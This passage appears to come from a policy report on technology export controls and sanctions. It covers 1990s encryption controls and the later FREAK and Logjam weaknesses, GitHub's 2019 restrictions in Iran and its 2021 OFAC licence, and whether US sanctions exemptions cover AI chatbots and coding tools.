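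American companies had more influence than the product counts alone indicate, because they made about half their sales abroad. Hoffman and colleagues cite Brokat, a German firm that entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than American browsers had. It grew from almost nothing to half the European market in about four years. The total cost to American companies is much less certain. The council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, though it considered a few hundred million dollars a year a plausible minimum. Companies also withheld some complaints because they feared that public criticism would hurt their next licence application.

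The court cases probably affected the source-code exemption more than the rules for commercial products. The government announced its new policy four months after losing the Bernstein appeal, and it exempted public source code before the rehearing could take place. The exemption removed most of what Bernstein was suing over. But the 1998 changes came before the appeal ruling and mostly helped businesses, whose products were not part of his lawsuit.

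Officials and experts had also begun to see encryption as a way to protect the country. The council's committee, led by a former deputy secretary of state, considered widespread encryption inevitable and, on balance, beneficial. It recommended allowing exports of 56-bit encryption and relaxing the controls gradually without ending them. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000, showing that even 56-bit encryption offered little protection.

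I find industry pressure the best explanation for the timing of the commercial changes.

Foreign products had been increasing in number for years without forcing a change in policy, and they mainly made the companies' complaints more credible. The new thinking about security gave officials a reason to accept a policy the companies already wanted.

### What the intelligence agencies gained

The government argued that encryption would hide the communications of foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. The National Research Council agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption by more than a trivial amount. American products dominated the market, few foreign companies offered encryption inside ordinary software, and most people used whatever encryption came with their software. Much of the traffic agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. The FBI also told the Council's committee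 that the controls might have slowed the sale of encryption within the United States, which helped the bureau's wiretaps.

It is unclear how much of this delay the controls caused. Few Americans used encryption either, although they could freely buy strong products, so a lack of interest explains part of the delay. The government has not published an estimate of how many foreign messages stayed readable because of the controls. If agencies learned of an attack by reading such messages, the evidence may still be secret.

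Export controls did not delay major powers, which built their own encryption, and the council acknowledged that the controls could not stop them. Nor did they delay determined small groups, which could download PGP. The controls therefore mainly delayed people and organisations that would have used encryption only if it came built into a product. Some of them were legitimate intelligence targets, since criminals and officials can be careless, but most were ordinary customers.

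### FREAK and Logjam

The weak export modes remained in web software long after companies had any legal reason to include them. In 2015 researchers published two attacks that used these modes against encrypted connections between browsers and websites.

When a browser connects to a secure site, the two first agree on a type of encryption. In the FREAK attack, which researchers disclosed in March, an attacker between them altered this negotiation so the server offered an old 512-bit export key. Some browsers had a bug that made them accept this key even though they had not asked for it. The attacker could then break the key in several hours with about $100 of rented computing power. Many servers reused the same export key for long periods, so breaking it once could expose many connections.

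Scans by the University of Michigan found that 36.7 percent of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were initially vulnerable. Among the million most popular websites, the figure was 9.6 percent. The NSA's public website was also vulnerable.

In May, a group that included some of the same researchers disclosed Logjam, which attacked a different method of agreeing on keys, Diffie-Hellman. It exploited a flaw in the design of the web's encryption protocol, so browsers without the FREAK bug could also be at risk. About 8.4 percent of the million most popular sites supported the weak export version of Diffie-Hellman. Most of those used the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do a week of calculation in advance and then break individual connections in about a minute.

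Software makers share the blame, because they could have removed the export modes after 2000 but often kept them so that old browsers and servers would still connect. No large-scale criminal use of either attack came to light, so the documented harm is the exposure and the cost of repairs. Even so, a weakness the government had required for foreigners was still putting Americans at risk fifteen years after the policy ended.

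Slower AI chips do not carry the same risk, because a chip with less computing power does not make anyone's connection easier to attack. The danger would be greater if a law required exported chips to contain tracking or remote shutdown features. An attacker who learned to misuse those features could affect every data centre with the chips, including any in the United States.

### The control on intrusion software

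The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom in 1996. Its members agree on lists of goods and software to control, and each country then writes its own rules. In December 2013 the members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the lists. They wanted to restrict commercial spyware, which researchers had found in use against activists in countries such as Bahrain.

The definition of intrusion software covered software that avoids detection or defeats a device's protections, and then either takes or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. This describes spyware, but also many exploits, the working demonstrations that security researchers write to prove that a flaw is real. The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the technology needed to develop it, but not the software itself. A researcher in Boston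 who sent a software company in Berlin a detailed explanation of an exploit might therefore be exporting controlled technology, even if the aim was to get the flaw fixed.

In May 2015 BIS proposed to require a licence for these items to every country except Canada. It received more than 250 comments, most of them critical, and promised to rewrite the rule. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because moving exploits out of Japan was legally difficult. It normally bought newly discovered flaws at the contest and reported them to manufacturers.

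In December 2017, Wassenaar members exempted from the control technology exchanged for responding to cyber incidents or for vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. BIS did not put its version into effect until March 2022, when it also created a licence exception for many other security exports.

The 2017 exemption depends on why people share information, which suits a field where attackers and defenders use the same techniques. It is less helpful when two independent researchers privately exchange an exploit to study it and neither is responsible for fixing the flaw. They may have to rely on another exception or publish their work. The members also kept controls on some software and equipment, so a researcher could be free to explain a technique but need a licence to send the tool.

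### How well the comparison fits AI

Model weights resemble encryption software in that copying them costs almost nothing and foreign suppliers offer them too. Chinese laboratories publish some of the strongest open-weight models, so a US ban on publishing weights would leave users abroad with good alternatives, as the encryption controls did.

The legal comparison is weaker because Bernstein and Junger won protection for source code on the ground that programmers read it and use it to explain ideas, and nobody can understand a model by reading a trillion numbers. Weights have some claim to be expressive, since researchers study them to learn how models work, but they look more like the object code that the Ninth Circuit panel declined to rule on. Printing weights would also be impractical, since a one-terabyte model, encoded as text at 3,000 characters a page, would fill more than 400 million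 pages.

Even if a court treated model weights as speech, the Sixth Circuit's reasoning would let the government restrict them if it could prove a real danger and show that the restriction would help. A licence requirement with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal would be more likely to be upheld than the secret letter that BIS sent to Anthropic in June 2026.

Chips have little in common with encryption software. The National Research Council noted in 1996 that governments could control encryption hardware in roughly the same way as traditional munitions, and the same is true of AI chips. They come from a few factories, each can run only so many calculations, and smugglers can move them but not copy them. Foreign competition is also much weaker than it was in encryption. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia, whereas by 1999 companies in 35 countries besides the United States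 made encryption products.

A group in Zagreb could keep using its copy of PGP whatever the US government decided, but a group that relies on a hosted chatbot loses access if the provider closes its account. The free-speech argument would also be harder for foreign users to make, because the Ninth Circuit panel based its decision on Bernstein's right to speak, not on foreigners' right to hear him. An excluded researcher in Khartoum would probably need an American company or customer willing to sue.

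The technologies also cause different kinds of harm. Encryption can hide a crime but mainly protects the person who uses it, whereas a capable AI model can also break into someone else's computer. Intrusion software is therefore a closer precedent for a model with strong cyber capabilities.

This difference changes how much a single user matters. The government worried about millions of people adopting encryption, and one more copy of PGP had almost no effect. But one copy of a sufficiently dangerous model could be enough to cause serious harm, which is a good reason to protect its weights.

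## GitHub and Iran, 2019 to today

The encryption cases of the 1990s protected people who wanted to publish source code, but programmers also need somewhere to keep unpublished code. In July 2019, many developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea suddenly lost access to their unpublished code on GitHub because the company had concluded that US sanctions required it to cut them off. In January 2021, GitHub restored full service in Iran under a licence from OFAC, although the sanctions stayed in force.

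GitHub keeps each project in a repository, which holds a program's files and a record of every change to them. Anyone can read and copy a public repository, but only the owner and invited colleagues can open a private one.

### What closed in July 2019

One of the first public reports came from Anatoliy Kashkin in Crimea, who maintained a free program for organising computer games. He wrote on 24 July that GitHub had restricted his account, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub Blocks Iran, Syria and Crimea-Based Users* (2019). Hamed Saeedi, a developer in Iran, reported the same a day later. Others learned that their accounts were restricted from an email or from an error message in place of their code. The notice in CNX Software's *Github Has Restricted Accounts of Users from US Sanctioned Countries* cited US trade control law and invited users to appeal if GitHub had flagged them in error.

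GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, used Twitter to explain the restrictions on 28 July. GeekWire reported that the company had closed private repositories and paid accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea, and that it also listed Cuba and North Korea as restricted. Public repositories stayed open, so a developer in Tehran could still copy other people's published code and contribute to open-source projects, but could not use GitHub to work privately with colleagues on an unfinished program. Restricted users could use the public service only for personal communications, not for business.

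GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) contrasted this partial closure with the approach of firms that block sanctioned countries entirely. Still, the closure came at a bad time for people like Saeedi. GitHub had begun offering unlimited free private repositories that January, so he had moved all his work there.

### Code that its owners could not retrieve

Saeedi complained that GitHub had given no warning and no chance to download a backup. *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*, from IASGE, a New York University project on preserving scholarly code, describes a doctoral student who had to ask GitHub on Twitter for the code behind a dissertation. Friedman replied to such complaints that GitHub, as it understood the law, could not give anyone advance notice. A GitHub support page also ruled out exports of disabled private repositories, according to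 Windows Central's *GitHub developers restricted in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, and other regions*.

How much a developer lost depended on what was on their own computer. Git, the software GitHub is built on, normally puts a full copy of a project's history on each computer used to work on it. Developers with a recent copy lost little code but couldn't reach the bug reports and discussions stored on the website, while someone who had just replaced their laptop could lose the code as well.

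Within days, GitHub let restricted users regain access to their private code by making it public, which they could not undo. If a rights group's repository held the names of contacts or the design of a tool for evading censorship, making it public would have exposed that information to the Iranian authorities.

GitHub's reading of the law is hard to check because Friedman did not cite a particular rule. IASGE asked which rule prevented GitHub from giving notice, and how its competitors had managed to do so. Before moving to Google's data centres, the rival service GitLab had advised users in sanctioned places to download their code. This is fairly good evidence that a company could give notice, but weaker evidence that it could allow downloads from restricted accounts, since GitLab's users could save their work while they still had normal accounts. GitHub's current policy still bars some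 categories of restricted user from downloading or deleting private code.

### Travellers, emigrants and the charge of discrimination

GitHub relies on internet addresses and payment records, which do not always show where someone lives. IASGE reports that GitHub restricted the account of an engineer who lived and worked in Finland. GitHub gives temporary travel and mistaken flags as typical reasons for restoring an account.

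Saeedi accused GitHub of targeting people by nationality, judging them on their whole history of activity rather than where they currently lived or connected from. His complaint appeared on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin. Friedman denied the accusation, saying the restrictions were "based on place of residence and location, not on nationality or heritage".

Saeedi's case doesn't show whether GitHub restricted accounts by nationality or by location, because he lived in Iran and either rule would have applied to him. The case of the engineer in Finland is better evidence, but GitHub could have restricted him because of old connections or payments from Iran, without considering his nationality. No public evidence contradicts Friedman's account of what GitHub intended. But a system that relies on past locations will make more mistakes about Iranians abroad than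 about their Finnish neighbours, who have no record of connecting from Iran, so its effect on emigrants can be much the same as selecting by nationality.

GitHub restricts an organisation if its key people or members show "sufficient ties" to a sanctioned place for which GitHub has no licence. This test is also looser than one based on residence, and a diaspora group could have trouble showing that its ties are insufficient.

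Users could appeal restrictions they thought were mistaken, and Friedman said GitHub could lift a wrongful one within hours. A later version of GitHub's *Individual Account Appeal Form* includes questions about where the user lives, where they have lived and travelled in the past two years, and why they used GitHub in a sanctioned place. It also requires both sides of a government identity document and a photograph of the user holding it. An activist who works under a false name would have to reveal their real identity to GitHub to get the account back. An appeal was pointless for Kashkin because he lived in Crimea and, as he explained in Silicon Republic's *GitHub has blocked developers from Iran, Syria and Crimea*, had to prove that he did not.

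Users filed 1,495 appeals in the second half of 2019 and 2,500 in 2020, according to GitHub's *2020 Transparency Report* (2021). GitHub approved 85 percent of the 2020 appeals, including 1,120 of the 1,382 from Iran. More than 2,000 people had therefore lost services that GitHub later found it could lawfully provide. The approval rate is not an error rate for all restrictions, because people in Kashkin's position had little reason to appeal. Nobody outside the company can calculate that error rate without the total number of restricted accounts, which the appeal figures do not include.

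### How GitHub got its licence

While the restrictions were in force, GitHub argued to OFAC that lawmakers had designed sanctions mainly for traditional goods and financial products, and that applying them to online services raised new legal questions. On 5 January 2021, GitHub announced the resulting licence to serve developers in Iran in *Advancing developer freedom*.

Friedman wrote that the company had spent two years showing OFAC how developers' use of GitHub advanced human progress, international communication and the US policy of promoting free speech. The restrictions had lasted a little over seventeen months, so either the talks began before July 2019 or he rounded up.

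The free speech argument was less obvious for GitHub than for a messaging app. Amir Rashidi, a digital rights specialist at the human rights organisation Miaan Group, said in Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* that earlier debates about sanctions had focused on tools ordinary people use to communicate. GitHub had to persuade OFAC that a tool for a fairly small number of professionals mattered too. Rashidi argued that these professionals build the software other people rely on, including programs for getting round censorship and protecting websites. Without GitHub, they might have to keep their work on Iranian servers that the state can search.

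OFAC granted the licence under the first Trump administration, which was otherwise tightening sanctions on Iran. It covers public and private services, free and paid, for individuals and organisations. GitHub gives the example of an Iranian university opening an organisation account to work with its students. People and organisations on US sanctions lists are still barred, as are certain government officials, and nobody may use GitHub on behalf of the Iranian government.

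An Iranian developer may also be unable to buy GitHub's paid services. GitHub accepts major credit cards, but outside companies process the payments and may refuse any from Iran.

The licence seems to have worked for users of the free service. The Iranian software engineer avestura, in *DELETE FROM users WHERE location = 'IRAN';*, describes losing access to private repositories, trying to run a private server as a substitute, and then regaining access to GitHub. By the same account, GitLab later banned everyone who had ever connected from an Iranian address and has never lifted the ban. GitLab did give its users better warning than GitHub had.

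### Did Iranian developers come back?

In *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*, Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how developers responded. They collected 156,493 public profiles from four places that had faced restrictions (Iran, Crimea, Cuba and Syria) and four comparison places (Russia, Greece, Kenya and Hong Kong), and recorded each user's total contributions per year.

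Activity among the Iranian users kept growing after the restrictions began. The study's measure of growth was 1.7 times as high in 2020 as in 2019 for Iran, and 1.5 to 1.8 times as high for the four comparison places. Judging by these numbers alone, the restrictions had hardly any effect.

The researchers then looked at 5,743 Iranian users who had registered by the end of 2019. Of these, 3,748 contributed during the restrictions and continued afterwards. Another 1,947, or 34 percent, stopped contributing, and about 96 percent of those returned once GitHub received its licence.

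That high return rate is almost meaningless because of how the researchers chose their sample. To limit it to active users, they removed everyone who had made no contributions in 2022. This excluded any developer who gave up on GitHub in 2019 and never came back, and those developers would have lowered the return rate. Applied strictly, the filter should have left nobody who failed to return, and the paper does not explain why 4 percent of the sample did not return.

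If the sample included another 1,000 Iranian developers who had left for good, the share who stopped would rise from 34 to 44 percent, and the share of those who stopped but later returned would fall from 96 to 63 percent. The real number of developers missing from the sample could be much smaller or larger, and the study provides no way to estimate it.

The 34 percent is also hard to interpret because people stop using GitHub for other reasons, such as changing jobs, finishing a degree or losing interest. Fan and colleagues did not calculate how many Greek or Kenyan developers took a similar break, so it is unclear how much of the Iranian figure comes from the restrictions. Yearly totals make the figure harder still to interpret, because only 2020 fell wholly within the restricted period, and someone who quit in August 2019 would still appear active for that year.

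The researchers took each user's location from what the user had written on their profile. They acknowledge that some of these locations are wrong and rely on the large sample to even out the errors. A large sample does not correct errors that are mostly in the same direction, and these may well be, since Iranians who feared losing their accounts had good reason to delete "Iran" from their profiles.

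According to the study, the 3,748 developers who carried on had found a way round the restrictions. Many may not have needed one, because public repositories were open to them throughout. A developer who lost a private project but kept fixing bugs in a public one would count as active. The study therefore provides little evidence about private collaboration, the part of GitHub that had closed.

The evidence shows only that thousands of Iranian developers kept contributing or resumed after the partial closure. No later study seems to have measured the closure's effect with better data. GitHub could do so from its own records, which would show monthly activity before and after July 2019, including that of users who never returned.

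### What is open today

GitHub's policy still differs widely between sanctioned places, and it has separate rules for Copilot, the company's AI coding assistant.

| Place | Ordinary GitHub services | Copilot without further authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | All, free and paid, under the OFAC licence | No |
| Cuba | Generally available, free and paid | No |
| Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | Limited, mainly free public repositories for personal communications | No |
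| North Korea | None | No |
| Syria | Private and paid features restored after the US relaxed its rules | Yes |

Some Iranian users report less access than the policy describes. In *The Right to Science Under Siege*, Jafarbeklou (2026) writes from Iran that foreign servers block users there from downloading a standard code library from GitHub. The article's screenshots show failures at other services, including Google's Gemini and the software platform Docker, but none at GitHub. The download may have failed because it also needed files from another company's server. A licence also doesn't help when the internet is down, and according to Jafarbeklou, by May 2026 Iran had been under an internet blackout for more than 70 days.

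### Why the licence does not bring Copilot

GitHub released the first version of Copilot in June 2021, five months after announcing the Iran licence. It classifies Copilot as a mass-market product under the surviving encryption controls and can supply it to most countries without a licence. GitHub says Copilot may not go to embargoed destinations, including Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Russia and Belarus, without authorisation.

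An Iranian developer can therefore keep a private project on GitHub, invite colleagues and, if the payment goes through, buy a subscription, but cannot lawfully use Copilot, the company's AI assistant, on the same code. GitHub does not explain why in its policy. OFAC may have declined to include Copilot in the 2021 licence, GitHub may never have asked for it to be included, or GitHub's lawyers may read the licence as covering only the services that existed then. The remedy depends on the reason. GitHub could apply at any time if it has not asked, but it would need a new argument if OFAC has refused.

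GitHub's actions in Syria suggest that the obstacle is legal rather than technical or commercial. When the United States relaxed both sanctions and export controls on the country, GitHub announced that it would make Copilot, private repositories and paid accounts available there, and it expected the changes to reach users within about a week.

A licence that lists particular services can become less useful even if no one withdraws it. If GitHub puts more of its new features into Copilot, Iranian developers will fall further behind developers elsewhere, even though they will keep everything they gained in 2021. A licence for a chatbot or a hosted model could have the same weakness if it named one product, because AI companies replace their models every few months. A licence for a type of service would last longer, but OFAC might be reluctant to approve capabilities it has not seen.

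### Could another company do the same?

GitHub itself has not repeated its success. In January 2021 Friedman said that the company was working on similar licences for Crimea and Syria. In the first half of that year, 455 of the 591 appeals came from Crimea, according to GitHub's *2021 Transparency Report* (2021), so demand remained. Nearly six years later Crimea is still restricted, and private accounts reopened in Syria only because US policy changed.

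The Iran example shows that the US government can let an American company offer ordinary users in a sanctioned country private and paid accounts while keeping its sanctions on the state. But GitHub is a large company owned by Microsoft, and it needed lawyers and engineers to make its case. Rashidi said that technology companies privately describe such an effort as too expensive, and that small ones could not consider it. In 2022 OFAC expanded its published permission for internet services in Iran with General License D-2. GitHub welcomed it as a way for other platforms to follow without going through the same process.

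An AI company that applied for its own licence could reuse much of GitHub's argument about free expression. It would probably face harder questions about misuse, because a capable model can help write the code for an attack as well as store it. A small company whose Iranian users would be a few dozen students and one rights group has little commercial reason to spend two years answering those questions.

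## Why legal exemptions often fail to restore access

OFAC's General License D-2, published in September 2022, lists blogging among the services that any American company may offer in Iran. But when Jafarbeklou tried to download the WordPress blogging app in Tehran in December 2025, the app store blocked the download because of the location.

Even under a general licence, a company has to conclude that its product qualifies and that offering it is worth the effort. It often also depends on a bank, a hosting firm and an app store that make their own decisions.

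### The Berman Amendment

The oldest exemption is the Berman Amendment of 1988, which stops the president from using the main sanctions laws to block trade in books, films and other "informational materials". Congress widened it in 1994 to cover newer formats such as CD-ROMs. An American newspaper therefore needs no licence to let people in Tehran read its website, and because the exemption is in the statute, OFAC cannot suspend it as it could a licence.

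OFAC reads the exemption narrowly, excluding material that does not yet fully exist at the time of the deal, most software under BIS's rules, and services for transmitting data. For example, an American publisher may sell a finished novel to a reader in Iran but may not write one to order for an Iranian customer.

OFAC's reading of the exemption distinguishes finished works from works made to order. A chatbot writes its answer after the user asks, so the answer resembles a work made to order. A published dataset is more like a finished work, and so, arguably, are the published weights of an open model. Courts have sometimes read the exemption more broadly than OFAC. In 2020, two federal judges blocked parts of the Trump administration's ban on TikTok, partly because the app carries videos and other informational materials. An AI company could cite those rulings, but TikTok's videos, unlike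 a chatbot's answers, exist before a user asks for them.

### From the first licence to D-2

OFAC first allowed free services for personal communication, such as email and chat, in March 2010, according to its *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations* (2024). General License D added paid services and some hardware in 2013 but still excluded domain names and commercial web hosting, according to Mondaq's *OFAC Issues General License Authorizing the Export to Iran of Services*. A revised version, D-1, followed in February 2014 and stayed in place for over eight years.

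The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Supporting Internet Access and Security for Civil Society in Iran* (2021) attributed companies' reluctance to serve Iranian customers largely to the vague wording of the D-1 licence. It was unclear exactly what counted as a "personal" communication, and the licence did not mention cloud hosting, on which most online services had come to depend. Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, DigitalOcean and GoDaddy all refused Iranian customers.

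OFAC fixed much of this with D-2, issued two days after the Iranian government cut off internet access for most of its 80 million citizens, according to U.S. Treasury (2022). D-2 dropped the word "personal" and named social media, video conferencing, collaboration platforms, online learning, automated translation, maps and user authentication. It also expressly allowed cloud services that support any of these, or any other lawful dealing with Iran.

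In May 2024 OFAC replaced licence D-2 with section 560.540 of its permanent regulations, although many people still use the old name. Soon afterwards OFAC capped the computing power of the laptops and tablets that companies may send to Iran, because it worried that someone could link many of them into a powerful computer.

The licence still excludes commercial-grade internet connections, web hosting for Iranian businesses, and nearly all dealings with people on OFAC's blocking lists. It also excludes paid services for the Iranian government. This matters to researchers because OFAC's general definition of that government includes bodies the state owns or controls, which probably covers public universities. A public university's staff may use a qualifying service that is free to everyone, but the university would need separate permission to buy the paid version.

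### Does the licence cover a chatbot?

The test under Section 560.540 is whether a service is "incident to the exchange of communications over the internet". OFAC calls its list of examples illustrative, so a service can qualify without being on it. The section doesn't mention chatbots or coding assistants. It does mention "chat", but OFAC chose that word in 2010, when it meant people typing messages to each other.

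A rights group that uses a chatbot to translate witness statements has a strong case, because automated translation is on the list. OFAC (2024) also accepts paid office software, so using a chatbot to draft a report is close to a use it already allows. But it rejects payroll software, so being useful in an office is not enough. A general chatbot can also analyse data and write programs. OFAC requires every program in a software bundle to qualify separately, and although a chatbot is a single service, a careful lawyer would see a similar problem with these other functions.

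The case for a coding assistant is weaker. OFAC tells companies to apply for a specific licence if they want to give certain development tools to Iranians who are building anti-censorship apps, so a general coding assistant is unlikely to qualify automatically. Section 560.540 accepts software in GitHub Copilot's export category, so Copilot's function is the likelier obstacle under this licence.

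Whether an exemption covers access through an API depends on what the customer builds. OFAC lets a cloud provider support non-Iranian customers who serve people in Iran if the information the provider has in the ordinary course of business shows that the customer is not blocked and offers a qualifying service. A Berlin company could therefore use an American model to translate messages in an app for users in Tehran. The provider would find it harder to approve a developer in Tehran who wants direct access, because it may not know what the developer plans to build.

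On the most reasonable reading, the licence covers a translation tool, arguably covers a general chatbot, and probably does not cover a coding assistant. A company that wants more certainty has to ask OFAC.

### What changed in 2026

Iran's government imposed another internet blackout on 8 January 2026. The US had widened its exemptions in response to a shutdown in 2022, but this year it narrowed several of them. On 24 August it announced Operation Economic Outcast, a sanctions campaign meant to push Iran to reopen the Strait of Hormuz and make peace. OFAC's *Suspension of Certain Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations General Licenses* (2026) lists five general licences that the agency suspended indefinitely. These covered academic exchanges, educational programmes in third countries, conferences, sport and family remittances, and did not include Section 560.540.

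An exemption that remains in force is less useful when related exemptions are suspended. American companies may still provide online learning platforms in Iran, but General License G, which allowed American universities to teach certain online courses to students there, is suspended. A university now needs a specific licence to teach those courses.

Such licences have become much harder to get. Under its *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations; Licensing Policy Update under Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), OFAC has presumed since 10 September that it will refuse applications involving Iran. It makes exceptions where the law requires them and in circumstances such as a risk to life. A company that is unsure whether its chatbot qualifies can still apply, but it should expect a refusal. The decision may also take up to a year, according to UC San Diego's guidance for staff, *Overview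 of Selected U.S. Sanctions on Iran* (2026).

OFAC also added technology to the sectors of Iran's economy in which it can sanction foreigners. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Announces Operation Economic Outcast Targeting Iran* (2026), OFAC can now act against technology dealings that involve no Americans, American goods or dollars. However, Davis Polk's *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026) argues that OFAC already had ample powers and was mainly signalling its priorities. A European AI company with a few hundred Iranian users might stop serving them because of the signal alone.

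### How a company decides

OFAC can impose a civil penalty on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. In 2025 the maximum for each violation was $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations are crimes, with prison terms of up to 20 years.

Actual penalties are usually far lower than the maximum. OFAC's calculation normally starts at $1,000 or less for a transaction worth less than $1,000, if it does not consider the case egregious. In 2020 Amazon paid $134,523 over orders from people in sanctioned places and on sanctions lists, although the maximum was more than $1 billion. A lawyer advising a small company has to mention both the likely penalty and the maximum, and the company's directors are likely to remember the maximum.

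The communications licence protects a provider unless it knows, or has reason to know, that a service is intended for the Iranian government or a blocked person. Even the government may use services that are free to everyone. An honest mistake about a customer is less dangerous than a mistake about the product, because if a chatbot turns out not to qualify for the licence, every account in Iran may be a violation.

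Suppose a small American company could serve 10,000 legitimate users in Iran with an AI writing and translation tool, and a tenth of them would pay $60 a year. The other figures below are also assumptions.

| Item | Yearly effect of serving them |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions from 1,000 users | +$60,000 |
| Computing for 10,000 users | −$20,000 |
| Legal advice | −$30,000 |
| Screening customers and reviewing flagged accounts | −$40,000 |
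| A 1 percent chance of a sanctions case costing $500,000 | −$5,000 |
| Total | −$35,000 |

Refusing to serve Iranian users costs a company almost nothing, because an engineer can block Iranian internet addresses in an afternoon. The risk of a fine is the smallest cost in the table, and the company would lose money on these users even without it. Each user brings in $4 a year after computing costs, so the company would need 18,750 users to cover the other $75,000 in costs. A large company can reach that number more easily and probably already employs sanctions lawyers.

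The calculation leaves out the users' losses. If each user values the tool at $10 a year more than they pay, refusing costs users $100,000 a year and saves the company $35,000.

A clear statement from OFAC that such tools qualify could remove the legal bill and most of the risk of a case, which would bring the company close to breaking even if its subscribers could pay. But *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (2026), a study of Iranian app stores, notes that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal do not operate in Iran. Without subscriptions, the company would lose $95,000 under the current rules and $60,000 under clearer ones.

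### Suppliers with their own rules

US banks may process payments from Iran for licensed services, but they may not debit or credit an Iranian account, so the money has to pass through a bank in a third country. The Center for Human Rights in Iran found that banks were reluctant to handle even lawful Iranian payments because they feared US penalties. In 2021, an Apple account also required a phone number, and Apple did not accept Iranian ones, so even companies willing to serve Iranians could not reach them through Apple's app store.

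If a service needs a cloud host, an app store, a phone-verification company, a payment processor and a bank, any one of them can keep it closed to Iranian users by refusing to accept them. If each is 80 percent likely to accept them and decides independently, the chance that all five accept is 0.8^5, or about one in three. The true chance could be higher, because suppliers read the same guidance and hear about the same fines, so they tend to make similar decisions.

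Suppliers outside the United States can have the same worries. Berger describes how OFAC fined a Swiss technology firm $7.8 million for using US servers to run part of a lost-baggage system for blacklisted Iranian airlines. A student's chatbot account is a very different matter, but a European company that rents American servers still has to check whether it may provide one.

### Services that stayed closed

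In December 2018 the workplace messaging company Slack closed the accounts of people who had connected from Iran, Cuba and other embargoed places. Some of them lived elsewhere, including a doctoral student in Vancouver. Slack said it had relied on IP addresses and held no information about users' nationality. Within days it apologised for closing some accounts by mistake, restored most of them and said it would in future block connections from embargoed countries instead of closing accounts. Under that policy, someone visiting family in Tehran would lose access only while there.

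D-1 was still in force at the time, so Slack could reasonably have doubted whether messages between colleagues were "personal". Amazon could have had similar doubts about cloud hosting when it blocked Iranians in 2019. The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *Tech Sanctions* reports that Amazon's decision pushed more Iranians towards unsafe hosting services. D-2 removed both doubts, at least for services that support communication.

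Three years later, in December 2025, Jafarbeklou tested access to online services over ordinary home connections in Tehran. Those still unavailable included Gemini, Docker, Google Cloud, GitLab and Google's research assistant NotebookLM. OpenAI's website loaded, but its list of countries for phone verification left out Iran, so nobody could register with an Iranian number. A virtual private network (VPN), which hides the user's location, did not solve that problem.

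One researcher ran these tests in one city, and there are no matching tests from another country. A message that the country is not supported clearly comes from the company, but Iran's own filter can also cause a dropped connection. Jafarbeklou attributes the exclusion mainly to overcompliance, which is convincing for some services and less so for others. WordPress and GitLab are good examples of overcompliance because blogging and collaboration platforms are on OFAC's list. Gemini is a doubtful case, for the reasons that apply to any chatbot. Autodesk, an engineering software company whose contract terms bar use in Iran, may be obeying the law, since simulating a bridge has little to do with communication.

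Duo, a service that confirms a user's identity at login, is another likely case of overcompliance. OFAC's list includes user authentication, yet UC San Diego tells its staff that Duo is unavailable in Iran and other comprehensively sanctioned countries. A researcher who travels there could be unable to log in to their university email even though they are legally allowed to read it.

### The case for caution

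Companies have good reasons to worry about who their Iranian customers are. In August 2026 OFAC sanctioned more than 20 people and organisations that it accused of helping to obtain sensitive technology for Iran's nuclear and missile programmes. It also sanctioned a criminal hacking group that it said took orders from Iran's intelligence ministry. U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Disrupts Iran's Global Shadow Banking Networks* announced sanctions on over two dozen more exchange houses, front companies and people who worked for them. Front companies use ordinary names and email addresses, and OFAC adds them to its sanctions list only after discovering them.

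Screening cannot fully separate front accounts from legitimate ones. Suppose 50 fronts are hidden among 10,000 legitimate accounts, and a check catches 80 percent of the fronts while wrongly flagging 3 percent of the legitimate accounts. It flags 40 fronts and 300 legitimate accounts, and misses 10 fronts. Staff then have to sort through 340 accounts, almost nine in ten of them legitimate, probably by asking for identity documents.

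The danger also depends on the product. A front company gains little from a translation tool but might gain a lot from a model that can find security flaws. A provider could reasonably refuse to offer such a model to customers it would accept for an email service.

Blocking a whole country is a poor way to stop front organisations because many of them operate from other countries. Cleary Gottlieb advises companies to take particular care over dealings in the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong, China and Singapore. A purchasing agent in Dubai has a local phone number and a working bank card, and so can get past a block on Iran that stops a student in Tehran. Companies may use country blocks mainly to protect themselves, since a block lets them show OFAC that they took a precaution.

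### After the law changed elsewhere

Syria is the clearest test of what happens when sanctions end. The US eased sanctions to a limited extent in January 2025, but this did little for technology because the new licence did not mention internet services. Peter Micek of the digital rights group Access Now complained that companies remained wary of US law "even after the legal bars are lifted". President Trump ended the main sanctions programme at the end of June 2025, and BIS relaxed its export controls about two months later. Within days, GitHub announced the return of its Syrian services.

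GitHub was unusually well prepared, and one company's speed is weak evidence about other companies. Some legal obstacles also lasted much longer. The United States did not remove Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism until 24 August 2026, according to Mr. Sanctions' *August 24, 2026* (2026). For more than a year after the sanctions programme ended, a cautious company could have cited that list as a reason to wait.

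Services returned more slowly when the United States kept an embargo and made exceptions to it. Google began offering its Chrome browser in Iran in January 2011, ten months after OFAC first allowed free communication software there, and continued to block IP addresses linked to the Iranian government. Cubans could not download Chrome until August 2014. Google said it had been working out what it could offer as trade restrictions changed. Google had many lawyers and a free product with an obvious role in communication. A small company whose product had a less obvious role could easily take longer or never try.

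When a sanctions programme ends, a company can largely go back to treating the country like any other, but an exception inside an embargo requires it to classify each product and keep checking each customer.

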